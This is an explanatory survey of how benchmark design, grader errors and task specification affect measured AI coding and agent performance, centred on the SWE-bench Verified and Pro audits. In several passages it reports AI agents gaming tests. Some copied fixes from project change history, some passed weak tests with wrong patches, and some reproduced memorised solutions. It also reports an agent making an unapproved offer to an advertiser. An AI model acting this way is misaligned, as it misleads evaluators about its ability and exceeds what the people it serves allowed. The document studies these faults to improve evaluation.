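# How task decomposition and scoping affect the measured reliability and checkability of AI outputs

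## What is measured when an AI's work is scored

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems compare them mainly by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results, and a score is usually the share of tasks that a system passes. Early benchmarks for language models consisted mostly of questions with one short answer. Newer ones use tasks such as repairing a program or changing a customer's hotel booking. A model does these tasks as an agent, which means it takes an action through a tool such as a command line or web browser, sees the result, and then chooses its next action.

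The score depends on many things besides the model, including the task's scope and decomposition. Scope covers what counts as part of the task, what the system may assume, and when the job is finished. Task decomposition is splitting a task, or the checking of its result, into smaller parts. For example, the system can be given a long job one piece at a time, or it can do the whole job while a judge checks the result claim by claim. Changing the scope or decomposition can change the score, and a better score may reflect better work or just work that is easier to mark.

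### From a bug report to a score

In an invented but typical case, a library tracks its loans with a program, and every loan lasts one month. A user writes, "The due date is wrong when I borrow a book on 31 January." The AI system receives this report, a copy of the code and an instruction to fix the problem. Together these make up the task specification, which is everything the system is told about what it should produce: the request, the context, the constraints and the criterion of success.

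The model works on the code through a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory and passes its actions to a computer. The model opens files, edits a few lines, runs the program and submits a patch, a list of changes to the code. A grader is whatever decides whether an output counts as a success. Here it is a set of tests hidden from the model, short programs that each run the repaired code and compare the answer with the correct one. If every test passes, the task counts as solved. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, has 500 tasks of this form, all from real reports on the code-hosting site GitHub.

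Suppose the patch fails. The model may have got the date arithmetic wrong, as most readers of the score will assume, or the task itself may be at fault. There is no 31 February, and the report doesn't say whether the book should come back on the last day of February or on 1 March. The program's maintainers chose the last day of February and wrote their test to match, so a patch that uses 1 March fails, even though that answer is also reasonable. A task like this is underspecified, meaning that its specification leaves out something the grader requires.

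The interface may also cause failures. For example, a harness might cut off a long error message just before the line that names the faulty function. Such effects can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the model Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified with two different harnesses. It solved 63.5% of the tasks with one and about 35% with the other.

The grader can accept a wrong output (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false fail). For example, if the only test uses 31 January, a patch that adds a special rule for that date will falsely pass, even though a book borrowed on 31 March still gets the wrong due date. A correct patch may falsely fail on some days and pass on others if the test depends on the clock of the machine it runs on.

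*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sorts such faults by which of two conditions they break. Task validity holds when a system can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to measure. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if and only if the system did the task. A score is good evidence of ability only when both hold. The missing due date breaks task validity because an able programmer can fail. A copy of the maintainers' fix in the files would also break it, because a poor programmer could then pass. The special rule for 31 January breaks outcome validity.

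Zhu and colleagues checked ten well-known agent benchmarks and found flaws of task validity in seven and of outcome validity in seven. The same flaw can fall under both. In *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service conversations, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes. On these, the grader passes any agent that leaves the bookings as they were. An agent that sends only empty replies therefore scores 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o scored. Zhu and colleagues classify this as a failure of task validity in one place and of outcome validity in another. Both seem fair, since the tasks take no ability to pass and the grader checks too little.

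### What grading errors do to a score

If the grader's error rates are known, their effect on the score is simple to work out. Let *c* be the true success rate, *f* the false-fail rate (the share of right outputs that the grader rejects) and *g* the false-pass rate (the share of wrong outputs that it accepts). Then:

observed pass rate = *c*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *c*)*g*

Suppose 70% of a system's patches are right (*c* = 0.70), and the tests reject 15% of the right patches (*f* = 0.15) and accept 10% of the wrong ones (*g* = 0.10). Out of 1,000 patches, the tests accept 595 of the 700 right ones and 30 of the 300 wrong ones. The benchmark therefore reports a success rate of 62.5% instead of 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same relation for language models that act as graders. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen worked out the correction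 that follows from this relation for screening tests.

Someone who has only the 62.5% cannot tell which of these situations produced it:

| True success rate | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 15% | 10% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 25% | 12.5% | 62.5% |

The system with a true rate of 50% needs a better model. The one at 80% needs better tests.

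Grading errors also squeeze the scale. With *f* at 0.15 and *g* at 0.10, a perfect system scores 85% and a system that never succeeds scores 10%, so a real improvement of ten points shows up as seven and a half. Below a true rate of 40% the score is too high, and above 40% it is too low. Anyone who knows both error rates can undo the damage by running the formula backwards:

*c* = (observed pass rate − *g*) / (1 − *f* − *g*)

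In the example this is 0.525 / 0.75, which gives back 0.70. Somebody has to mark a sample by hand to find *f* and *g*. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. At an observed pass rate of 30%, it takes about 200 hand-marked examples to narrow the true rate to an interval of ten points, however many answers the judge has marked.

Scoring errors are harder to correct for when comparing systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can differ from one model to the next, in which case a shared correction introduces a bias of its own. Suppose two systems each fix 70% of bugs, and the tests wrongly pass 10% of each system's incorrect fixes. The tests also wrongly fail 5% of the first system's correct fixes and 15% of the second's, because the first happens to write code in the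 style the test authors had in mind. The first system scores 69.5% and the second 62.5%, a seven-point difference that comes entirely from the tests.

All of this assumes that each output is either right or wrong. Lee and colleagues make this assumption explicit by treating disagreement among human judges as absent or already resolved. On many tasks, human judges do disagree, and their disagreement remains unresolved.

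### Poor methods or poorly bounded tasks

Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, call a task ill-defined when its goals, constraints or criteria are underspecified, ambiguous or inherently subjective, so that someone has to interpret what counts as success without a fixed standard. This definition covers the library bug, where one more sentence in the bug report would settle what counts as a fix. It also covers a request for a clear summary of a long document, where no extra sentence would bring all competent readers to the same verdict.

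Researchers disagree, often only implicitly, about whether evaluation is hard because the methods are poor or because the tasks are poorly bounded.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) focuses mainly on methods. In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. Caban also argues that faults multiply across the stages of an evaluation, which has to produce tasks, often simulate a user, and judge the result. If those stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of what they should capture, the evaluation keeps 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. The calculation is a useful illustration, but Caban presents it only as a heuristic, and the paper could not quantify the judging stage in any of the five benchmark set-ups it examines.

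Zhou and Shbita put more weight on the tasks. In one of their experiments, they tested a dummy program that always answers "AAA" on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions. It scored 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. IFEval's grader applies fixed rules, such as checking whether a text has the right length or contains a certain word. The rules worked as written, but the benchmark's scope was the problem, because it leaves out whether the answer has anything to do with the question. Zhou and Shbita want benchmark authors to write down which aspects of behaviour they measure and which they exclude.

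The two positions overlap. Caban concedes that careful judging cannot correct for a biased set of tasks, and Zhou and Shbita blame methods too, especially the habit of combining several criteria into one score. When they asked small models to turn descriptions into diagrams, better prompts raised one model's logic score from 67.71 to 80.58, while its overall score fell.

One can tell the two problems apart by giving the specification and a few outputs to several competent people. If they agree with each other but not with the grader, the method is at fault, and the formula above can correct the score. If they disagree with each other, there is no true success rate for the formula to recover, and someone has to tighten the specification or decide whose judgement counts. The answer to the dispute will therefore probably differ from task to task, and a benchmark with hundreds of tasks can easily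 have both problems.

### Average success and consistency

Users care about reliability, meaning how consistently a system succeeds over repeated runs and small changes in conditions. An average score doesn't show this, even when the task and grader are sound. Runs differ because models generate text partly at random, and in practice differences remain even when that randomness is set to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their set-ups ten times on the same 500 tasks, and the best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A gain of two or three points on a single run may therefore be luck.

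Suppose a system succeeds at a task in 80% of independent runs. The chance that it succeeds in all of eight runs is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The same calculation applies to a job with eight independent steps that must all go right, if each succeeds 80% of the time. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which for the same system and eight attempts is above 99.999%.

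The 17% holds for a whole benchmark only if every task is equally hard for the system. If the system always passes 80 tasks out of 100 and never passes the other 20, the average is still 80%, but the share of tasks it passes eight times out of eight is also 80%. If it always passes half the tasks and passes the rest 60% of the time, that share is about 51%. For an average of 80%, the share can range from 17% to 80%. For this reason, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) computes the all-attempts figure for each task first and then averages, which gives a different quantity from raising the overall average to the eighth power.

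Real systems fall in between. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, and ran every task 20 times. Two of the models had nearly the same average:

| Model | Average success | Passed all 20 runs | Passed some runs | Passed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 tasks | 160 tasks | 106 tasks |
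| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 tasks | 334 tasks | 45 tasks |

If all the tasks had been equally hard, neither model would have passed even one task in a thousand on all 20 runs. Claude Opus 5 is much the better choice for a company that can find out in advance which tasks suit the system, while GPT-5.4 is much the better choice for one that can retry and recognise a good result.

A broken task or a faulty test can also make a model fail every time. Other models' results can help identify tasks where this isn't the cause. Kimi-K3 had a lower average, 57.4%, but there were only 31 tasks it never passed. It must therefore have passed at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed, so those tasks were possible and the grader could accept an answer to them.

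Inconsistency can also do harm beyond the wasted attempt. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday office work, the best agent, Astra 6.2 max, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. Of the 94 tasks with three runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. It solved the remaining 32 tasks in the first group on some runs but not others, and in 16 of these a failing run did something the task prohibited. In one case, the agent made an advertiser an unapproved offer.

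In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider three qualities besides consistency: robustness when conditions change, predictability (whether a system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad its failures are). Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability. A system that fails a task every time gets a perfect score on their measure of consistency, so that measure is meaningful only alongside the system's average score.

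Some evaluations express average success as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length here means the working time a skilled human needs.

### Degrees of checkability

Checkability is how cheaply, quickly and accurately someone who did not produce an output can tell whether it is right. It varies enormously. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives a range of examples. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as doing the sum. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and it would take years to find out whether a new diet is any good. (Whether checking is usually easier than producing is a dispute of its own.)

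Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a checker can test a solution within seconds
- it can test many solutions at the same time
- its verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely
- it can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them

Wei claims that AI is easiest to train on tasks that meet these conditions, because each attempt then yields a quick and trustworthy signal. The list is just as useful for grading. The library bug scores very well on speed and volume, since a computer can run the hidden tests on thousands of patches. It fails on agreement until somebody settles the due date. The quantities *f* and *g* measure the fourth condition. One could rank patches by how many tests they pass, though a patch that fails a single test may be nearly right or useless.

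Preparation can make a task easier to check, as Wei also notes. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem in mathematics, and with a good set of tests, nobody needs to read the code. The library's maintainers did this preparation when they fixed the bug themselves and wrote down the correct dates, so every later patch is quick to check. But the tests cover only the cases the maintainers thought of. A colleague who spent half an hour reading the patch would notice the special rule for 31 January, but no one would spend that long on each of thousands of patches.

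Decomposition is another way to make checking easier. A judge can check a single claim from a long report in minutes by looking up one source, and several judges can divide the claims between them. However, they may not check whether the claims, even if all are true, together answer the question the report was supposed to settle.

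## SWE-bench: what three rounds of audits found wrong

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, where users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers discuss before accepting. The pull request usually contains new tests as well as the fix.

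Each SWE-bench task pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it. As with the library bug, the AI system receives only the issue and the old code, and hidden tests grade its patch. The patch must pass two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so it should show whether the patch resolves the issue. The second set passes on both versions, so it should show whether the patch broke anything else.

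Making tasks this way takes little effort because developers have already written the problems, solutions and tests. But they wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix, and they wrote the issues for colleagues who could ask questions.

### The 2024 review

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task on two scales from 0 to 3, one for how underspecified the issue was and one for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 made the task unfit for use. OpenAI took the harshest of the three ratings, so a single developer could exclude a task.

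In one task from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a user asked whether a function was meant to accept a setting called `copy` and then ignore it. The tests pass only if the function warns that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing their pull request. A patch that makes the setting work instead will fail.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks for these or other reasons and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. The two flag rates add up to 99.4%, but OpenAI dropped only 68.3% of the tasks, so at least 31.1% of all tasks must have had both flags. That is at least four in five of the tasks flagged as underspecified.

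GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of short tasks, which may explain some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, as one would expect if the review had mainly removed impossible tasks.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI picked out the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the results as percentages, from which the approximate numbers of tasks follow:

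| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't describe | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faulty tasks | 59.4% | 82 |

The tests for the task pylint-4551 enforce a detail of one solution, a function name that doesn't appear in the issue. A user wanted Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, to include programmers' notes on what type of value a variable should hold. The developer who made the change added a function called `get_annotation`, and the new test file imports it by name. If a patch draws correct diagrams but uses a different name, Python stops with an error at the import and never runs the tests in that file.

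In sympy-18199, the tests cover behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. SymPy is an algebra library, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds the whole numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a*. For example, 0⁵ and 17² both leave no remainder when divided by 17, but the function doesn't return 0. A short patch can fix this. However, the original pull request also resolved two other issues and made the function work for divisors that aren't prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, so a patch that does everything in the description still fails.

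The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of Verified. This is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't review 362 of the 500 tasks. If no system could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a system that scored 80.9% would have failed only about 14 sound tasks. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks of this kind, which OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If a system scored 80.9% and its passes included 31 of the 82, it would have failed about 45 sound tasks instead of 14.

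The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where faulty tasks are bound to be more common than in the whole benchmark. This selection also makes weak tests hard to find, because a wrong patch that passes looks like a success. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed 5.3% of Verified tasks without resolving the issue. They give an example from seaborn, a charting library that crashed on missing values when fitting a curve. The test checks only the case where a data point is missing both coordinates. One patch passed by removing missing values from each coordinate separately, but it stops with an error when a point is missing just one coordinate.

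### Memorised solutions

Because of GPT-5.2's 31 unlikely successes, OpenAI looked for contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. One of the 31 was django-14725, from the web framework Django. Its tests need a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was 4.1).

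OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every Verified task. GPT-5 had the description, the original fix and the tests, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. Judge models rated how much task-specific information the answers contained. For the answers with the most, they also checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself.

All three models had memorised some material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of a task's description and fix from little more than the task's ID. The published example for GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence. Given a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when there is no username, GPT-5.2 wrote a two-line fix that a good programmer could have worked out. But the fix also correctly treated a missing password the same way, which is less obvious.

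These examples show that contamination occurred, but not how much it raised any model's score, and OpenAI gave no estimate. The company stopped reporting results on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The data company Scale AI designed SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. People wrote a list of requirements and an interface description for each problem to make the tasks less ambiguous. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

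OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews. In the first, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before looking at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

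The agents and the engineers started from the same 286 tasks, so neither could catch a fault that the filter had missed. They also disagreed somewhat about the kind of fault, with their categories overlapping in 74% of cases. OpenAI used four main categories:

- tests that enforce details the prompt doesn't specify
- prompts that omit requirements the tests enforce
- tests that check too little of the requested feature
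- prompts that mislead the model or contradict the tests

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, in which the description calls for one space but the hidden test requires two.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had warned against Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it in February. Its author audited 100 random tasks with Claude's help and often found tests that barely checked the required function. In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, people should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Weak tests were less prominent in OpenAI's audit, where the agents judged them the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. Part of this difference may be due to how the tasks were chosen,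 since a random sample includes many tasks that models pass without arousing suspicion.

### How systems pass broken tasks

The best system's score of 80.3% on Pro means it passed about 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks are sound by the agents' count, and 482 by the engineers'. Even if the system passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'.

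Weak tests account for some of these passes. The agents flagged weak tests in 4.1% of tasks (about 30), and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69). Even if the system passed all of those tasks, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with some other fault by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'.

A model might have memorised solutions, although in February OpenAI had found less contamination in Pro than in Verified, but looking them up was easier. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the fix from the project's change history. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found that one frontier model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. The other 114 account for almost 16 points of its score.

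A system can also guess what the tests require, and a project's existing code often suggests a name or the wording of an error message. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models read each task's description and tests and judge whether some reasonable fix would fail the tests. They counted a task as too strict if both models judged that one would, which was the case for 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro. The 30 best submissions to Verified solved an average of 31% of the strict tasks and 88% of the others. Aggarwal and Hu note that an agent that passes a strict task may have guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the code or recalled it from training. To tell these apart, they suggest asking models for the detail with and without access to the code, and comparing models released at different times.

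### Strict tests or incomplete descriptions?

In February, OpenAI classified the fault in sympy-18199 as "wide" tests. A footnote in its July audit renamed the category "underspecified prompts", which places the same fault in the task description instead of the tests. The February report also describes the 59.4% in two different ways, first as tasks whose tests reject correct solutions and then as tasks with faults in the tests, the description or both.

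Either name can be defended, because the fault is a mismatch between the description and the tests, and changing either one would remove it. For sympy-18199, one could add the two missing issues to the description or delete the tests for them. For pylint-4551, one could tell the system to write a function called `get_annotation` or test the diagrams directly. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) classifies a task as underspecified if necessary information appears only in the patch. By this rule, the description of pylint-4551 is at fault, whereas OpenAI blames its tests.

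In autumn 2026, two groups made opposite repairs. Dan and colleagues revised SWE-bench Pro by changing task descriptions, and never edited a test to fit a description. In 119 tasks, they mainly added requirements that the tests already enforced. They kept a change only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, wrote a passing solution from the new description. In one task, from the security scanner Vuls, the test requires an application to appear as "Sample", but systems had been reporting "Sample.app" and none had passed in the earlier runs. After the engineers added that the ending should be removed, all five systems in the comparison passed. The best system, Claude Opus 5, scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark.

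Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, then checked that the new tests still rejected the unrepaired code and accepted the original fix. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the issue itself, 61% passed the new tests. If all of these patches were correct, each of the 30 best submissions would gain between 6.6 and 12 points.

Some of the patches that passed only after their tests were loosened are probably wrong. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had found too strict, and 29% of failed patches then passed. Most of these passes came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered.

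The choice of repair affects what the benchmark measures. After the change to the Vuls task, a system has to follow an instruction that it previously had to guess. Adding too much detail to a description would give away the solution, and *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had already criticized Pro for "requirements inflation", where the listed requirements often included details that no test checked. Looser tests let the system find its own solution but risk more false passes. A benchmark with fuller descriptions is more informative for people who give an AI system detailed written orders, while one with looser tests is more useful to those who pass on raw bug reports.

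Whether the tests or the issue description is at fault depends on what the description should contain. Aggarwal and Hu used 112 tasks from the 2024 review in which all three developers thought the issue was clear and the tests were likely to reject valid solutions. If the description is treated as a bug report, there is good reason to blame the tests, since nobody expects a bug report to name the functions in its own fix. But a benchmark designer who sees the description as a complete exam question could reasonably blame it for leaving out those names.

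Writing task descriptions from scratch doesn't eliminate underspecification. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, whose prompts were written from scratch, yet *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of its 113 tasks as underspecified. The missing details may do little harm, though. In one of these tasks, the prompt can be read two ways, but the official tests check only a case where both readings give the same result.

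### Faults on one side only

Other faults are clearly in either the tests or the description. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Flipt has an "is not one of" operator, which should return true when a value is missing from a list. The developers had programmed it backwards, and their tests expected the wrong answer. They later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old tests. The fault here is in the tests, because rewriting the description to match them would turn the task into a request for a bug.

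Similarly, shortening the NodeBB description to match its weak tests would leave out registration without an email address, which was the point of the change. Dan and colleagues chose not to write new tests, so they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks they put in the weak-test category. The software around the tests can also be at fault. In one task, the test environment lacks a program the test needs, so the test never runs and the grader counts this as a failure.

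A task description can be flawed on its own if it gives away the answer. One description in SWE-bench Pro named the function to change and the surrounding block of code that needed updating. The engineers rewrote it to describe only the behaviour they wanted.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of Pro's 731 tasks. They classify 156 as having requirements missing from the description or contradictions between the description and the tests, which could be fixed by changing either one. Another 303 had a fault in only one place: 22 had descriptions that gave away too much, 34 had weak tests, and 247 had problems with the grading software or environment. The other 21 are miscellaneous. Many of the 247 fixes were technical changes, such as running only the relevant tests, and may not have affected any scores. In OpenAI's February audit of Verified, about 75 of the 82 faulty tasks had tests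 that went beyond the description. Most of the false fails in that audit could therefore be blamed on either the description or the tests, while the fault is much clearer for false passes and technical failures.

### Other benchmarks and the multiplied-validity model

Zhu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with *τ-bench*, where empty replies pass 38% of the airline tasks. They attribute this problem to the tasks in their introduction and to the grader in their detailed assessment. The designers could fix it by removing the impossible requests or by checking that the agent explains its refusal to the customer. Another flaw is in the grader alone. For some tasks, it checks only whether a reply contains certain text, so an agent that prints the whole database passes. Counting the impossible tasks, such an agent scores 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail ones.

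OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate ordinary computer programs, gives scores that are too low. Its grader checks for particular elements on live websites, and changes to those sites have broken 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. The fault is in the grader, but they classify it under task validity because their checklist requires an environment that doesn't change.

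SWE-bench Verified passed all of their task-validity checks. They considered its tasks solvable because each has an original fix that works. The February audit showed that a working fix doesn't prove a task can be solved from the issue alone. The original fix for pylint-4551 passes because its author chose the function name used in the tests, and the issue doesn't give that name.

Caban's proposal of August 2026 to multiply validity across stages depends on separating such faults. The tasks, the simulated users and the judging each get a number between 0 and 1, and the product is an upper limit on the validity of the whole. Caban takes the task numbers mainly from Zhu and colleagues:

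| Benchmark | Task validity | Finding behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 0.59 | Stronger tests changed 41% of the Verified leaderboard |
| *τ-bench*, retail | 0.62 | Empty replies pass 38% of the airline tasks |
| OSWorld | 0.72 | Broken checks lowered a score on Chrome tasks by 28 points |
| WebArena | 0.97 | Grading faults distorted scores by 1.4 to 5.2% |

The validity figure for SWE-bench is based on changes in rank, which small corrections can cause when scores are close together. The same stronger tests found wrong passes in only 5.3% of tasks, which would give a validity of about 0.95. The 82 tasks OpenAI found faulty would give at most 0.84. For *τ-bench*, Caban applies a result from the airline tasks to the retail tasks, where empty replies pass only 6%. Multiplying by Caban's figure of 0.88 for simulated users who speak Standard American English gives 0.55 with the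 airline result and 0.83 with the retail one.

Caban gives no number for judging because the model defines it as agreement between judges, which is meaningless when a fixed set of tests alone decides the result. Caban acknowledges this, and also acknowledges that the model assumes independent faults at each stage.

The assumption of independence is the more serious problem. Caban believes that, among these benchmarks, only *τ-bench* has its fault at the same stage in both classifications. Yet Zhu and colleagues' detailed assessments put the *τ-bench* fault under the grader and the OSWorld fault under the task. If experts can't agree on which stage a fault belongs to, they may count it twice. Suppose 16% of a benchmark's tasks have tests that don't match their descriptions. Counting this fault once gives a validity of 0.84, but counting it under both tasks and judging gives 0.84 × 0.84, or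 about 0.71, for the same benchmark.

The product also doesn't show the direction of the error. Empty replies make scores on *τ-bench* too high and broken checks make scores on OSWorld too low, but both reduce validity. It would be more useful to list each faulty task once and record whether it causes false passes or false fails. For SWE-bench Verified, the published audits would give this list about 82 tasks that mostly cause false fails and about 26 that allow false passes.

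## Code that passes its tests and code that maintainers accept

Even a perfect set of tests checks only what a patch does when it runs. Maintainers also want other programmers to be able to read the change, and they usually expect it to come with documentation and new tests. SWE-bench leaves these requirements out of the task's scope. This keeps grading easy, but it means that a company can't assume it could use 60% of the patches from an agent that scores 60%.

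METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has twice compared the two standards by having people read the patches.

### Eighteen tasks from two projects

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, used 18 real tasks from the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the tasks without seeing the developers' tests, and its code passed those tests 38% of the time.

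METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches for five kinds of fault and judged that none could be merged into the project without changes.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
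| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

One of the four passing patches was a false pass in the ordinary sense, since its core function was wrong. The other three did what the issue required but lacked things the tests didn't check. Faults outside the core function were about as common in passing patches as in failing ones.

One task shows how tests can miss a fault. It asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text by visible characters, so that it never splits an emoji made of several code points. The agent's code counts the characters in a way that always gives at least one, then checks whether the count is zero. Because this check never has any effect, no test of the function's output would reveal it, but a careful reviewer would probably want it removed.

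METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch fit to merge, about a third of the time the developers had spent on the whole task. The estimate is a rough guess by people who didn't work on either project. Both projects are also large and strict, and METR used a fairly basic agent. Four passing patches are too few to estimate reliably how often agents' code is unusable, but the result was a good reason to run a bigger study.

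### Blind review by maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 projects. Four active maintainers from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the tasks. Five models from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote the patches. For each patch, a maintainer decided whether to merge it or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

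Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests had wrongly rejected any acceptable patches. For its main result, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests.

Maintainers can also be inconsistent or unusually strict. To measure this, METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

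Reviewers who turn down a third of the patches that their own projects once accepted will probably turn down some good AI patches too. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model whose patches maintainers merge 34% of the time gets a corrected rate of 50%, because they accept its work half as often as human work. The average gap between the test score and the merge rate was 34.9 points before this correction and 24.2 points after it. These two gaps imply roughly the following averages:

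| Measure | Average over the five models |
|---|---|
| Attempts that pass the tests | 57.6% |
| Attempts that maintainers would merge | 22.7% |
| Merge rate after the correction | 33.4% |

Maintainers accepted about 39 of every 100 AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68 of every 100 human patches.

This is the usual correction for grading errors, with the maintainers as the grader. METR in effect assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good patches and accept no bad ones. If maintainers also accept 5% of bad patches, the corrected merge rate falls to about 28% and the gap grows to almost 30 points.

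The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. From sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty.

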